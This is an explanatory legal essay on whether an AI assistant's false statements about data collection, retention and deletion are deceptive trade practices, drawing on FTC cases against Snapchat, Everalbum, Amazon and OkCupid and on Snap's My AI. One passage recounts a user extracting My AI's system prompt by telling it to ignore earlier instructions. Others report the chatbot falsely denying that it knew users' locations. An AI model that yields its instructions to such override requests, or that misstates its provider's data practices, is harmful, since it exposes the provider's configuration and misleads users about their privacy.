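# Should False AI Statements About Data Handling Be Treated as Deceptive Trade Practices?

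## What the law calls deception, and what an assistant can say about data

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions about themselves and the companies that run them. Suppose a user asks "Do you keep what I tell you?" and the assistant says no, although the company stores the conversation. Perhaps nobody at the company wrote or wanted that answer, but a commercial service has still given its user false information about itself, and the user may go on to share things that a true answer would have discouraged.

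Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, bans deceptive trade practices in the US, and every state also has its own consumer protection law. Agencies and courts developed this law around advertisements, labels and salespeople. It clearly covers a company's written privacy policy, but it is much less settled whether it covers an answer that software composes on the spot. Here, "provider" means the company that offers the assistant to the public, whether or not it built the underlying model. A "data-handling statement" is anything the provider or its assistant says about what user data the provider collects, keeps, uses, shares or deletes.

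### The three elements of deception

The FTC set out its working definition of deception in October 1983, in a policy statement based on its decided cases and written in reply to a House committee's inquiry (FTC, 1983). It repeats the definition in the latest overview of its powers (FTC, 2025). A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, which means likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

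A claim can be express or implied. The words of an express claim establish its meaning, while consumers have to infer an implied one. The old Listerine label placed "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" immediately before a line recommending the mouthwash for colds and sore throats, and the Commission found that together they implied it would cure, prevent or ease colds. When the implication is less obvious, the Commission needs outside evidence that reasonable people draw it, such as surveys, expert opinion or consumer testimony. Omissions can also deceive. A dealer who sells a late-model used car at close to list price without disclosing hard prior use lets the buyer assume there was none. But sellers have no general duty to disclose everything customers would find useful. An omission is deceptive only if the missing fact would correct a false belief that the seller's words or conduct created.

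The Commission judges a claim by the overall impression it creates, looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", so fine print seldom corrects a false headline. In a case against the grocer Giant Food, the examiner found that very few readers, if any, would bother to read the disclaimer. A case against a car dealer, Peacock Buick, is closer to the chatbot's situation. The dealer's contracts stated correctly that buyers did not need credit life insurance to get financing. The Commission held that this did not cure the deception, because salespeople had in some instances talked customers into ignoring the warning. But in one contest promotion, the Commission accepted that the fine print corrected a misleading headline, because nobody could enter without reading it.

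The rule covers only reasonable misunderstandings. The Commission's stock example of an unreasonable one is the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, and a baker is not liable for a customer who believes it. A material practice is deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and a seller whose words have two reasonable meanings is liable if one of them is false. If a company aims its message at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the Commission considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it.

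None of the three elements requires intent. The Commission asks whether a practice is likely to mislead, and it need not show that anyone was misled. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) calls it well settled that a company's motive is irrelevant to liability. The FTC's proposal on AI accuracy, which Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes, affirms the same rule. But a footnote in the proposal distinguishes steering a model's output by design from hallucinations, which are false statements that nobody designed the model to produce. Disregarding intent makes sense if the purpose is to protect the customer's choice, because a false belief harms that choice equally whether the seller lied or made a mistake.

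Materiality is often the easiest element to prove. The FTC presumes it for express claims and for claims about health, safety or a product's central characteristics, although a company may rebut the presumption. A claim can be material because it affects how people use a product, even if it does not affect whether they buy it. One complaint against Volkswagen concerned inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which owners would follow long after buying the car. Consumers' preferences do not have to be sensible either, so a claim that a service does not store conversations is material if people prefer such a service.

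Section 5 also bans unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Deception depends on what a company led people to believe, but a practice can be unfair even if the company disclosed it accurately.

### Who enforces the ban, and with what remedies

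The FTC can bring a case before an administrative law judge and obtain an order to stop, or it can go to a federal court for an injunction. Recovering money is harder. For decades the agency used its injunction power, Section 13(b) of the Act, to recover consumers' losses and companies' profits directly in court. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), a case about deceptive payday lending. The Court held unanimously that Section 13(b) authorises injunctions but not monetary awards, and it reversed an order to pay $1.27 billion.

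The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) sets out the remaining two-step route to recovering money for a first violation. The agency must first complete an administrative case and obtain a final order. It must then sue in federal court, within three years of the violation, and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". So the company's knowledge matters a good deal to whether it must pay, even though it did not matter for liability. A provider that had no reason to suspect its assistant's error could be ordered to stop without owing any money. A provider that had user complaints on file about the same false answer would be in a weaker position.

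The FTC can seek civil penalties, which go beyond repaying losses, in still narrower circumstances. *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), in the online federal rulebook (eCFR), sets the current maximum at $53,088 per violation. The FTC says it can seek that sum from a company that breaks an existing FTC order against it, knowingly breaks a formal trade rule, or knowingly repeats a practice the agency has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else. Some statutes, including the one on children's online privacy, also carry penalties. None of these covers a false answer given to an adult user by a provider with no FTC history.

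State attorneys general face fewer of these limits. Carter (2018), in *Consumer Protection in the States*, surveyed all fifty state laws and found that nearly every state allowed civil penalties for a first violation, with maximums between $1,000 and $50,000. Only Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming required proof in every state enforcement action that the business acted knowingly or intentionally. In most states, then, an attorney general could seek penalties over an assistant's false statement that nobody planned, though some of these details will have changed since 2018.

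The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act through what it told, and did not tell, young users about risks on its platforms. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who used the platform because they lacked proper information about the risks, or who would have stayed away had they known. The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in all. Meta said it would appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. The case was not about chatbot answers, but penalties for them could be calculated the same way. If an assistant gave 20,000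 residents the same false answer about storage, and a court counted each as one violation at that rate, the maximum would be $100 million.

Businesses object to this kind of multiplication. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Unfair Practices, Unfair Enforcement* (2020) argues that states can turn a single act into a multimillion-dollar penalty whether or not anyone was misled. That worry is fair where a court counts every copy of an advertisement, but it applies less to the New Mexico instruction, which based the count on people for whom the missing information would have made a difference.

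States have already begun suing AI companies. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* against Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, alleges unfair and deceptive practices toward children and other consumers. According to Mondaq's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI*, the state accuses the company of repurposing previously collected user data for model training and of concealing material facts about its data collection. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's safety risks and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

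Consumers cannot sue under Section 5, but they can sue under state consumer protection laws, whose restrictions are a serious obstacle in privacy cases. Carter lists 22 states, including California, where a consumer must have lost money or property. A person who confided in an assistant because of a false answer has usually lost neither. Seven states, including New York, also require proof that the practice affects the public at large. A New York couple lost a deception claim against their mortgage lender on this ground. The lender's staff had repeatedly told them to stop making payments and then charged them late fees, but the couple had not shown that it treated other customers the same way. A chatbot user with a single screenshot has a similar problem, but it may be easier to solve because a plaintiff can ask an assistant the same question a hundred times and count the false answers.

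New York has since widened its law to cover unfair and abusive practices, but only the attorney general can enforce the new provisions (DLA Piper, *New York enacts the FAIR Business Practices Act*, 2026). The law already allowed both public and private enforcement against deception (HSF Kramer, 2026).

### What there is to say about data

A provider does several separate things with a conversation, so an answer to "Do you keep what I tell you?" can be true of one and false of another.

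| Term | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Collection | What the provider takes in: the text and files a user supplies, and also what the app picks up by itself, such as location or device type |
| Retention | How long the provider keeps data, including after a user deletes it from view |
| Training use | Using people's conversations to train or improve a model |
| Human review | Employees or contractors reading conversations, for instance to investigate abuse or grade answers |
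| Sharing | Passing data to anyone outside the provider, such as a supplier, an advertiser, a court or the separate company that built the model |
| Memory feature | A function that saves details from earlier chats and feeds them to the model in later ones |

Users most easily confuse memory with retention. A language model does not ordinarily change while someone talks to it. For each reply, the provider's software sends the model the conversation so far, along with any instructions from the provider, and the model generates the next piece of text. When a new chat begins, the model receives nothing from the old one unless a memory feature supplies it, but the provider's servers may still hold a full copy. An assistant can therefore truthfully say that it has no access to last week's conversation even though the provider still stores it. Turning off the memory feature changes what the model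 receives but does not necessarily delete anything.

### The opening exchange under the test

The answer "no" is an express claim, and it is false about retention. The 1983 statement leaves little room for a provider to argue that the answer was true in another sense because the model itself carried nothing forward. A user who asks whether "you" keep something could reasonably mean the company, and a seller is liable for the false meaning even when a true one is available. A correct privacy policy elsewhere on the site probably does not help much either, since Peacock Buick was not excused by the accurate contracts its customers had.

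Materiality looks straightforward to establish, although the FTC's usual presumption fits badly. The FTC presumes that express claims are material partly because a business would not bother to advertise something it thought customers did not care about. But nobody at the business may have chosen what the assistant said about data. The user's question is better evidence that the answer matters. People also decide what to disclose based on who will keep it, and that decision is conduct regarding the product even when the product is free.

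The first real dispute is over who made the representation. Section 5 applies to a company's acts and practices, and a provider can argue that a sentence generated by its software, contradicting its own policy, is not the company's statement. A Canadian tribunal faced the question of whether to attribute a chatbot's words to its provider when an airline disowned its chatbot's advice. If attribution fails, the case would have to rest on the provider's own conduct, such as offering an assistant that invites questions about privacy without equipping it to answer them.

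The other dispute is over whether a reasonable user relies on the answer. Providers can point out that chatbots are known to make mistakes, that many carry a warning saying so, and that the privacy policy is a click away. These points are relevant under the 1983 statement because the Commission considers how familiar the public is with a product and whether the information is available elsewhere. But Sayyed discusses a figure from the FTC's 2026 proposal, that over 90% of the time users accept AI output without checking it, and concedes that it may establish reliance. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers all kinds of output, and people who don't check a recipe might still look up what happens to their medical history. It also measures what users do, not whether doing so is reasonable.

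The subject matter favours the user, though. The FTC is slower to act where a product is inexpensive, frequently used and easy to evaluate, because sellers who mislead customers there lose repeat business. Sayyed thinks many AI services fit that description, but acknowledges that some outputs are harder to evaluate than others. Statements about data storage are among the hardest, because a user can try out a recipe but can't inspect the provider's database. The assistant is also the provider's own product, answering a question about the provider. Only a significant minority of reasonable users would need to believe the answer, and for an assistant aimed at teenagers, the relevant user is an ordinary teenager.

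## Written promises about deletion: Snapchat, Everalbum and Amazon Alexa

The FTC accused Snapchat in 2014, the photo app Everalbum in 2021 and Amazon in 2023 of keeping data after leading users to believe it would be gone. All three companies settled, so no judge decided whether their statements were deceptive. The cases show what the FTC is prepared to treat as a representation about data, but they would not bind a court in a dispute over a chatbot.

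### Snapchat's disappearing messages

Snapchat lets people send photos and videos, called snaps, with a timer of up to ten seconds. It advertised that a snap "disappears forever" once the timer runs out. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Snapchat, Inc.*, identifies false statements in several parts of the service.

| Where the words appeared | What Snapchat told users | What the app did |
|---|---|---|
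| App store pages, 2011 to 2013 | The sender would find out if the recipient took a screenshot | On older iPhones, recipients could avoid detection by quickly pressing the Home button twice |
| FAQ page, October 2012 to October 2013 | "No, snaps disappear after the timer runs out" | Recipients could save snaps with outside tools and keep them indefinitely |
| Privacy policy, June 2011 to February 2013 | Snapchat did "not ask for, track, or access any location-specific information" | From October 2012 the Android app sent location data to an analytics company |
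| Sign-up screen, before September 2012 | "Enter your mobile number to find your friends on Snapchat!" | The app also collected every name and number in the user's address book |

The FAQ entry is the closest to a chatbot exchange. Its answer to whether anyone could view an image after its time had expired was an unqualified no. But the app stored videos in an unprotected part of the recipient's phone, so the recipient could copy them by connecting the phone to a computer. The timer also worked only in Snapchat's official app. Other developers released apps that logged in to the service and ignored the timer, and ten of these on Google Play had as many as 1.7 million downloads.

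The FTC alleged that Snapchat knew outsiders could defeat its app's deletion feature, which weakened a possible defense that the app itself worked as described. A security researcher warned the company in June 2012 that it would be "pretty easy" to write a tool for saving images, and the trick for copying videos was public by that December. A commentary in the National Law Review read the complaint to mean that a developer must revise its privacy claims once it is on notice that others are widely marketing tools that undermine those claims. The FTC did not strictly need these facts to prove deception, but they made it harder for Snapchat to present the claim as an innocent mistake.

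The location statement, by contrast, became false in October 2012, when Snapchat added a tracking tool to the Android app without updating the privacy policy. The FTC did not allege that the statement was false when Snapchat published it in 2011. Android itself notified users that the app might access their location, but the FTC brought the charge anyway.

Snapchat's sign-up screen contained no false statements. The FTC objected because users would infer from a request for one phone number that Snapchat would take nothing else. An assistant can mislead in the same way if a user asks about all the data it collects and it truthfully names only one kind.

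For each count, the FTC set out what Snapchat had represented and then what was true, without separately arguing that users' understanding was reasonable or that the claims were material. It hardly needed to argue this for the disappearing messages, since they were the main reason to use the product. The presumption of materiality gave less support to the address-book count, which rested on an implied claim about a side feature. Because Snapchat settled, that count was never tested in court.

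The FTC's *Snapchat, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2014) describes an order prohibiting Snapchat from misrepresenting how far it protects users' privacy, including the extent to which it deletes messages after viewing. Snapchat also had to set up a privacy programme and have an outside assessor report on it every two years for twenty years. The order required no payment, but any breach exposes Snapchat to civil penalties. The order was still in force when the company added a chatbot.

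### Everalbum's deactivated accounts

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people had installed. The FTC's *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc* quotes the messages shown to users who chose to deactivate their accounts. The first warned that they would "permanently lose access to" a stated number of photos and albums. A second screen read "You will lose access to your account and we can't undo this", with buttons marked "Cancel" and "Delete".

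The company was more explicit with customers who asked about deleting an account. In multiple instances it told them how to deactivate and added that "this will permanently delete all photos and videos stored on your account". In its more cautious privacy policy, the company promised that "we will try to delete your information as soon as possible" and warned of delays and leftover backup copies.

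In fact, until at least October 2019, Everalbum indefinitely kept the photos and videos of everyone who had deactivated an account. About 36,000 people deactivated their accounts between January 2017 and the complaint.

The two screens were literally accurate, because users did lose access, but the "Delete" button implied that their photos would be deleted too. The support reply said so directly. The FTC put the screens, the replies and the privacy policy in a single count, and the policy's cautious wording did not protect the company. A warning about delays and backups might excuse a slow deletion, but Everalbum had no practice of deleting these photos at all. Cautious wording would likewise not excuse an assistant that says its provider "may" keep some data for a while when the provider keeps everything permanently.

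Of the written statements in these cases, the support reply is the best precedent for an assistant's answer. It was a private reply to one customer's question, a job many companies now give to chatbots, and the FTC quoted it again when it explained the case to other businesses.

The complaint's other count concerned a help article about face recognition, which Ever used to group photos by the people in them. In the article, Everalbum told users that by having the feature on, "you are letting us know that it's ok" to use data about the faces in their photos. This was true in Texas, Illinois, Washington state and the European Union, where the app had asked users first. It was false elsewhere, because until April 2019 the mobile app applied face recognition by default and offered no way to turn it off. An AI assistant can easily make the same mistake of giving all users one answer when its provider's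 practices vary by country or type of account.

There was also some evidence of materiality for this count. When the app asked users to choose, about a quarter of the roughly 300,000 who responded turned face recognition off, so having the choice affected what a substantial minority did.

The Commission voted 4-0 on the settlement in 2021. According to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*, the final order prohibits misrepresentations about the collection, use, disclosure, retention or deletion of information. The FTC also required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos from deactivated accounts, the numerical face descriptions it had derived without users' express consent, and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

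### Amazon's recordings, transcripts and location data

Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, saves each request as an audio file and a written transcript. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), filed at the FTC's request, concerns what happened when users tried to delete these records. Amazon told users on its privacy settings page that they could view, hear and delete their voice recordings whenever they liked, "one by one, all at once" or automatically. It repeated this assurance on an FAQ page.

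Until mid-2019, when an Alexa user chose "delete recording", Amazon deleted the audio but left transcripts in other storage, where it could keep using them to improve its products. The play button and the written text both disappeared from the user's screen. The government argued that the promise to delete recordings implicitly covered transcripts. The disappearing text made that reading more natural, though Amazon could have replied that it had deleted the recordings as promised. An AI assistant could face a similar charge if it told a user "I've deleted that conversation" after removing it only from the chat history.

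The location data is a better comparison for an honest error. Amazon told users of the Alexa phone app that they could delete their location information, but deletion requests did not reach some copies in secondary storage. Amazon discovered the problem in February 2018 and wrongly recorded it as fixed that October. In April 2019 it found that the problem remained, and took corrective action in September. It kept finding further deletion errors until early 2022.

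Nothing in that history suggests that Amazon planned for these deletions to fail, but the government still charged deception because users had asked for deletion and Amazon had not carried it out. This supports treating a false AI answer as deceptive even if nobody at the provider intended it. The support is limited, though, because Amazon knew about the fault for years and never told the affected users. A provider that corrected a false answer within days of learning about it would be much more sympathetic.

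The complaint also charged Amazon with unfair practices, including failing to make sure that it honoured deletion requests and failing to tell users when it had not. For a time, Amazon had also given about 30,000 employees access to voice recordings, though roughly half of them had no business need for it. The unfairness charge did not depend entirely on Amazon's promises. The government argued that users could not avoid the harm because they could not check whether Amazon had deleted their data. That reasoning could matter if a court refused to treat a chatbot's words as its provider's own.

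### What children's privacy law added

The $25 million penalty in the Amazon case may be a poor guide to the penalty for a false deletion promise, because the complaint requested civil penalties only for violations of the children's privacy rule, which the FTC issued under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles.

| | Children's privacy rule | Deception under Section 5 |
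|---|---|---|
| Who it protected here | Children under 13 and their parents | Alexa users of any age |
| Keeping recordings indefinitely | Unlawful beyond what is reasonably necessary, even if disclosed | Unlawful if the company misled users about it |
| Deleting audio but keeping transcripts | Breached the duty to delete a child's data at a parent's request | Made the promise of deletion false |
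| Civil penalty requested | Yes | No |

If Amazon had described its practice accurately, it would have avoided the deception charge but still faced the children's privacy charge. A provider that misled adults about deletion, and had no earlier order against it, would probably receive an order like Snapchat's, without a penalty.

The Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) contains the settlement terms, which Amazon accepted without admitting or denying the allegations. Amazon must not misrepresent, expressly or by implication, the extent to which it keeps or deletes voice and location data. It must delete that data when users ask and publish instructions for making the request. The order defines Alexa to include any comparable service that succeeds or replaces it. If a later version falsely told a user that Amazon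 had erased a recording, the FTC could argue that Amazon had violated a court order, but it would still have to show that the spoken answer was a misrepresentation by Amazon.

### When the FTC makes a company delete its models

A company that has trained models on photos keeps the benefit even after it deletes the photos. The Everalbum order therefore required the company to delete the models as well. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, called this an "important course correction", the JOLT Digest reported. In January 2025, the FTC (2025) listed five cases in which it had barred training on improperly obtained data: Everalbum, the camera company Ring, the education platform Edmodo, the security software company Avast, and Kurbo, a weight-management app owned by Weight Watchers.

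Everalbum's loss of its models makes more sense as a response to the face recognition count than as a penalty for breaking its deletion promise. The company had used people's faces without properly asking them. It had also wrongly kept photos from deactivated accounts, but its software left those photos out of all four sets of training data it built between 2017 and 2019. The order therefore does not quite support the view that a company which breaks a deletion promise loses its models.

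Even on that count, the order covered every model developed with Ever users' photos. It did so although, for the last dataset, Everalbum used only faces from the photos of users who had turned on face recognition or agreed to it in a pop-up message. One justification is that the message asked about creating albums of the user and their friends, not for permission to build a face recognition product for business customers.

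Amazon got milder terms. After deleting a user's data, it may not use that data to create or improve a model, but the order expressly allows it to keep using models it made earlier.

For AI assistants, the case for deleting a model depends on what the false answer was about. If an assistant said its provider did not train on conversations when the provider did, the model was trained partly on data the provider obtained through the false statement. If the assistant was wrong about how long the provider stores conversations, the error may have contributed nothing to the model. Everalbum's models also did only one task, whereas a general assistant's model draws on an enormous body of material, and the affected conversations may be a tiny part of it. Deleting the entire model would usually be out of proportion, and the Amazon terms look like a more realistic starting point.

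### The 2024 warning to AI companies

In January 2024, FTC staff applied these cases to companies that sell access to AI models, such as a developer whose model powers a bank's customer service chatbot. The FTC warned that such companies may be liable if they break their privacy commitments, including promises not to train on customers' data. It told them to honour a commitment "regardless of how or where" they made it. It also warned that omitting a material fact about data collection could be as serious as making a false promise, citing the Everalbum help article as an example.

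The warning also said that the FTC had made companies delete models built with unlawfully obtained data. Its footnote cited the Amazon case, but Everalbum was the better example because the Amazon order did not require the company to delete existing models.

The phrase "regardless of how or where" is broad enough to include a chat window. But the staff's examples were promotional materials, terms of service and online marketplaces, all of which contain text a company chose to publish. The staff did not discuss whether a sentence written by a model is a commitment by the company.

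The post is staff guidance and has no legal force of its own. It was written while Lina Khan chaired the FTC, and her successors have discarded some of the agency's AI work from that period. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reported that at least three posts on AI had vanished from the FTC's website in 2025. The January 2024 post was not one of the three named, and it appears to have still been online in July 2026. Its main point would hold even if it were removed, because the FTC enforced companies' privacy promises before Khan's tenure and has continued to do so since.

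### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The FTC's current leadership, however, has signalled more caution about materiality. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Christopher Mufarrige (2026), who directs the agency's consumer protection bureau, gave his personal view that privacy is "often a secondary characteristic" of a product, unlike its price or function, and that claims about such characteristics may be less likely to be material. He cited economic research suggesting that many people will give up personal information for little compensation, but accepted that some products advertise privacy as a core attribute.

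This argument would not have helped Snapchat, because disappearing messages were its selling point. It might help the maker of a general-purpose assistant, since most people probably choose one for other reasons. But the argument is about customers in general, and it is weaker for those who ask about storage. The research on compensation doesn't settle the point either, because people who accept a few dollars for their data know they are giving it up, unlike people who receive a false assurance.

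Most of the recent cases that Mufarrige described as protecting children online were not based on privacy promises. In September 2025 the FTC sued Iconic Hearts, which runs the anonymous messaging app Sendit, for collecting children's personal information without notifying parents or getting their consent. The suit's deception claims concerned the app's messages and paid memberships. The case was still in court in March 2026. Disney paid $10 million in another children's privacy case, over the labelling of its YouTube videos.

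In the clearest recent case about a privacy promise, the FTC accused the dating service OkCupid in March 2026 of giving an unrelated AI developer access to nearly three million user photos, along with location and other information. OkCupid's privacy policy had promised not to share personal information except in the ways it listed. The developer was Clarifai, a face recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. According to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), Clarifai did not pay for the data or provide any service in return.

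The FTC alleged that after a news story revealed that Clarifai had the data, OkCupid told the media and its own users that it was not involved with the company. According to the complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup* (2026), OkCupid told users who asked that any implication of sharing was false. These denials are especially relevant to assistants because a user who asks one where their data goes could receive nearly the same false answer. The important difference is that the FTC alleged deliberate concealment by OkCupid and its corporate affiliate Match, including attempts to obstruct the investigation.

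The settlement permanently prohibits both companies from misrepresenting how they collect, use, disclose or delete personal information, and what their privacy controls do. It imposed no financial penalty. Venable calls the case the first privacy action under Section 5 since Andrew Ferguson became chairman, and notes that the order did not require a compliance programme or notice to users. The order is therefore lighter than the one against Snapchat twelve years earlier, although the allegations were arguably worse.

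Although the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the company certified the photos' deletion to the agency on April 7. Clarifai later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them. So a developer that receives data in breach of someone else's promise may come under pressure to discard its work even if no order requires it to.

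### From written text to generated answers

In these cases, the FTC treated buttons, help articles and individual support replies as representations, just as it did advertisements. A provider would therefore gain little by arguing that its assistant's false answer was customer service and not marketing.

But people had written or approved the words in all of these cases, including Snapchat's FAQ answer and Everalbum's statements to customers about deletion. Each company could have checked its statements against its own practices before making them. A provider cannot review every sentence its AI assistant will produce, because the assistant composes new ones for each conversation. The provider can test the assistant on likely questions about data and correct any false answers it finds, but a rare one may still get through.

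Fixed text also makes a case easier to prove. The FTC could establish, to the month, when Snapchat's FAQ answer was online, and everyone who opened the page saw the same words. The Amazon order requires the company to keep a copy of each unique advertisement or piece of marketing material about collecting, keeping or deleting the relevant data. A similar duty for an AI assistant's answers would require the provider to save parts of users' conversations, possibly including conversations users had asked it to delete.

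How much these precedents help depends on where the false answer came from. If an assistant repeats an outdated help page, the company wrote the false statement, so the case differs little from Snapchat's. If the company's instructions to the model contain the error, people at the company are again responsible for it. The precedents offer much less guidance when the company's documents are all accurate and the model makes up an answer that contradicts them.

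## Snapchat's My AI: how an assistant comes to misstate what it collects

In 2023, Snapchat added My AI, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's models. My AI told users that it did not know their location, although Snapchat's owner, Snap, was giving it their city. This contradicted Snap's own published description of the chatbot, which accurately disclosed the access.

### The location denial and Snap's response

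Snap launched My AI for paying subscribers in February 2023 and for everyone else that April. Users soon posted screenshots of its answers about location. In one set, which drew more than a million views, My AI said it did not know where the user was and then identified the nearest McDonald's. Kahn and Robison (2023), in *Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location*, reported getting similar results in their own chats.

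David An, a software developer and mathematics student in Illinois, received the same reply from My AI every time: "I do not have access to your location information". An had also used prompt injection to read My AI's system prompt, the instructions that a provider gives a model before a conversation begins and that users don't usually see. An asked My AI to ignore its earlier instructions and then print the first few lines of them. The output showed that the model received the user's city and local time. Snap had told it to act as a "kind, smart, and creative friend" and not to mention the user's location "unless it's particularly relevant to the dialogue".

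A model can make up text when someone asks for its instructions, so An's result would be weak evidence on its own. But Snap later confirmed its main points to the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap sent each query to OpenAI with some of the user's earlier queries, Snap's rules for the chatbot and a note of whether the user's stated age was between 13 and 17. Snap also sent the user's city if they had let Snapchat access their location.

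For those users, the denial was false whether "I" meant the company or the model. Snap held their location, and the model's input included their city. Snap therefore could not have argued that the company stored the information but the model had no access to it, as a provider might about an old conversation.

Snap's spokesperson first told Kahn and Robison that My AI was an experimental chatbot that "learns over time" and sometimes gave incorrect answers, which users should report. Five days after their article, Snap's *An Explainer* (2023) announced that the company had updated My AI to make clear when it was and wasn't aware of a user's location. Snap added that the chatbot collected no new location data and that a notice at first use told people it might draw on information they had shared with Snapchat. Snap also said that if someone stopped sharing their location, the change might take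 "a little time" to reach My AI, but the Washington Times (2023) noted that the company did not say how long.

Five days compares well with the years Amazon took to fix its deletion of location data. But paying subscribers had been using My AI since February, and Utah later alleged that Snap employees knew the feature made up answers. Knowing that in general is different from knowing about this particular false answer, and the difference would matter if the FTC tried to recover money. The quick correction suggests that Snap could have given My AI the right answer from the start.

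The first-use notice would probably not have helped Snap much, because it was general and My AI's denial was a response to a direct question. The denial was also plausibly material, since a user who believes the app doesn't know their location has no reason to look for the permission and turn it off.

Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told Kahn and Robison that accusing My AI of lying was a misunderstanding, because lying requires intent and chatbots have none. Section 5 does not require intent, so this would not be a defence. Aitken also thought it "very reasonable" to expect a chatbot to explain its privacy settings, which supports the view that a reasonable user would believe the answer. But she added that asking a bot does not replace reading an app's privacy statements, and Snap could have made the same point.

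### The FTC's referral and the state lawsuits

In January 2025 the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Department of Justice. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) describes the subject as the chatbot's deployment and the "risks and harms to young users" that allegedly resulted, and does not mention location. The complaint was not public, so it is not known whether it included the location denial.

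The FTC opened the investigation to check whether Snap was complying with its 2014 settlement, though it also looked for other violations. The settlement bans Snap from making privacy misrepresentations. If My AI's words counted as Snap's own, a false denial about location might breach that ban and expose the company to penalties that most providers would not face for a first offence.

In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson opposed the complaint, arguing that it misread Section 5 and violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. He became the agency's chairman soon afterwards. In September 2025, another commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, said the public did not know what had happened to the complaint, according to Newsio's *FTC commissioner questions status of Snap AI chatbot complaint* (2025). The referral shows the FTC was willing to act against a chatbot's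 provider, but it is not a precedent on false answers about data.

In its complaint against Snap, the Utah Division of Consumer Protection (2025) quotes My AI telling a test account registered to a 15-year-old that it was designed to give helpful information while "respecting your privacy and keeping our conversations secure". The state lists this among Snap's assurances to users, alongside the company's own statements, and alleges that all of them were false and misleading. Utah has therefore already attributed a chatbot's words to its provider, though it does not explain why they should count as Snap's. The quotation is vague enough that Snap could call it a general expression of good intentions. Utah makes a more specific allegation about Snap's written privacy policy, which said that Snap did not share private communications with service providers, although OpenAI received what users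 typed to My AI.

Utah also objects to how Snap describes Ghost Mode, a setting that hides users from their friends on Snapchat's map. When users turn it on, the app displays the message "your friends can't see your location". That is accurate, but the state argues that users reasonably take it to mean that Snap and My AI have also stopped tracking them. Snap disclosed on a support page that My AI still received the location, but Utah says the app did not link to that page.

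The Salt Lake Tribune's *How Snapchat gets Utah kids hooked* (2025) reports a passage that Snap had originally kept redacted. According to the state, internal documents show that Snap instructs My AI that "if Ghost Mode is on, you still know their location". Utah cites this line as evidence of hidden tracking. But a model would need this kind of instruction to answer a question about Ghost Mode truthfully, so providers should not have to fear that writing one will count against them.

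West Virginia filed its own suit in November 2026. In *McCuskey sues Snapchat for child safety, cites two deaths*, Dickerson (2026) reports that the state accuses Snapchat of misleading families about protections for children. The suit repeats the allegation about Ghost Mode, according to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026).

The ICO investigated a narrower question: whether Snap had properly assessed My AI's privacy risks before the launch. In October 2023 it provisionally concluded that Snap had not. It closed the case in May 2024 after accepting a fifth version of the assessment. It made no finding on Snap's wider compliance with data protection law, so the outcome does not show that My AI's answers were accurate.

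### Why a model cannot see what its provider stores

An assistant usually can't check its own company's records, though people naturally assume it can, as an employee might. The model works only from what it learned in training and the text that the provider's software sends it. That text includes the conversation and the system prompt, and may also include selected account details and help centre pages. After the model generates a reply, the software may check the reply before displaying it, store the conversation and send parts of the conversation to other companies.

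The provider's software stores, deletes and shares user data outside the model. If a user asks "Do you keep this?", the question does not by itself trigger a search of any database. The model can answer correctly only if the right information was in its training text or the software supplied it, for example in the system prompt or a retrieved document. Giving the model a persona, meaning a character to play, affects the tone and content of the answer but does not make it better informed.

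The same division explains the spokesperson's remark that My AI "learns over time". Utah quotes OpenAI's warning that its GPT-4 model "does not learn from experience", but Snap had given My AI a memory feature and could also update its instructions.

### Where false answers come from

Training text goes out of date. Anthropic, for example, did not train on consumer conversations by default until it changed its policy in September 2025. A model trained only on earlier text would tend to describe the old policy. A model can also wrongly apply text about other products to its own. Ordinary language models have no access to anyone's location, and many descriptions of chatbots include that fact. My AI may have been repeating this disclaimer, though the public evidence does not establish why it answered as it did.

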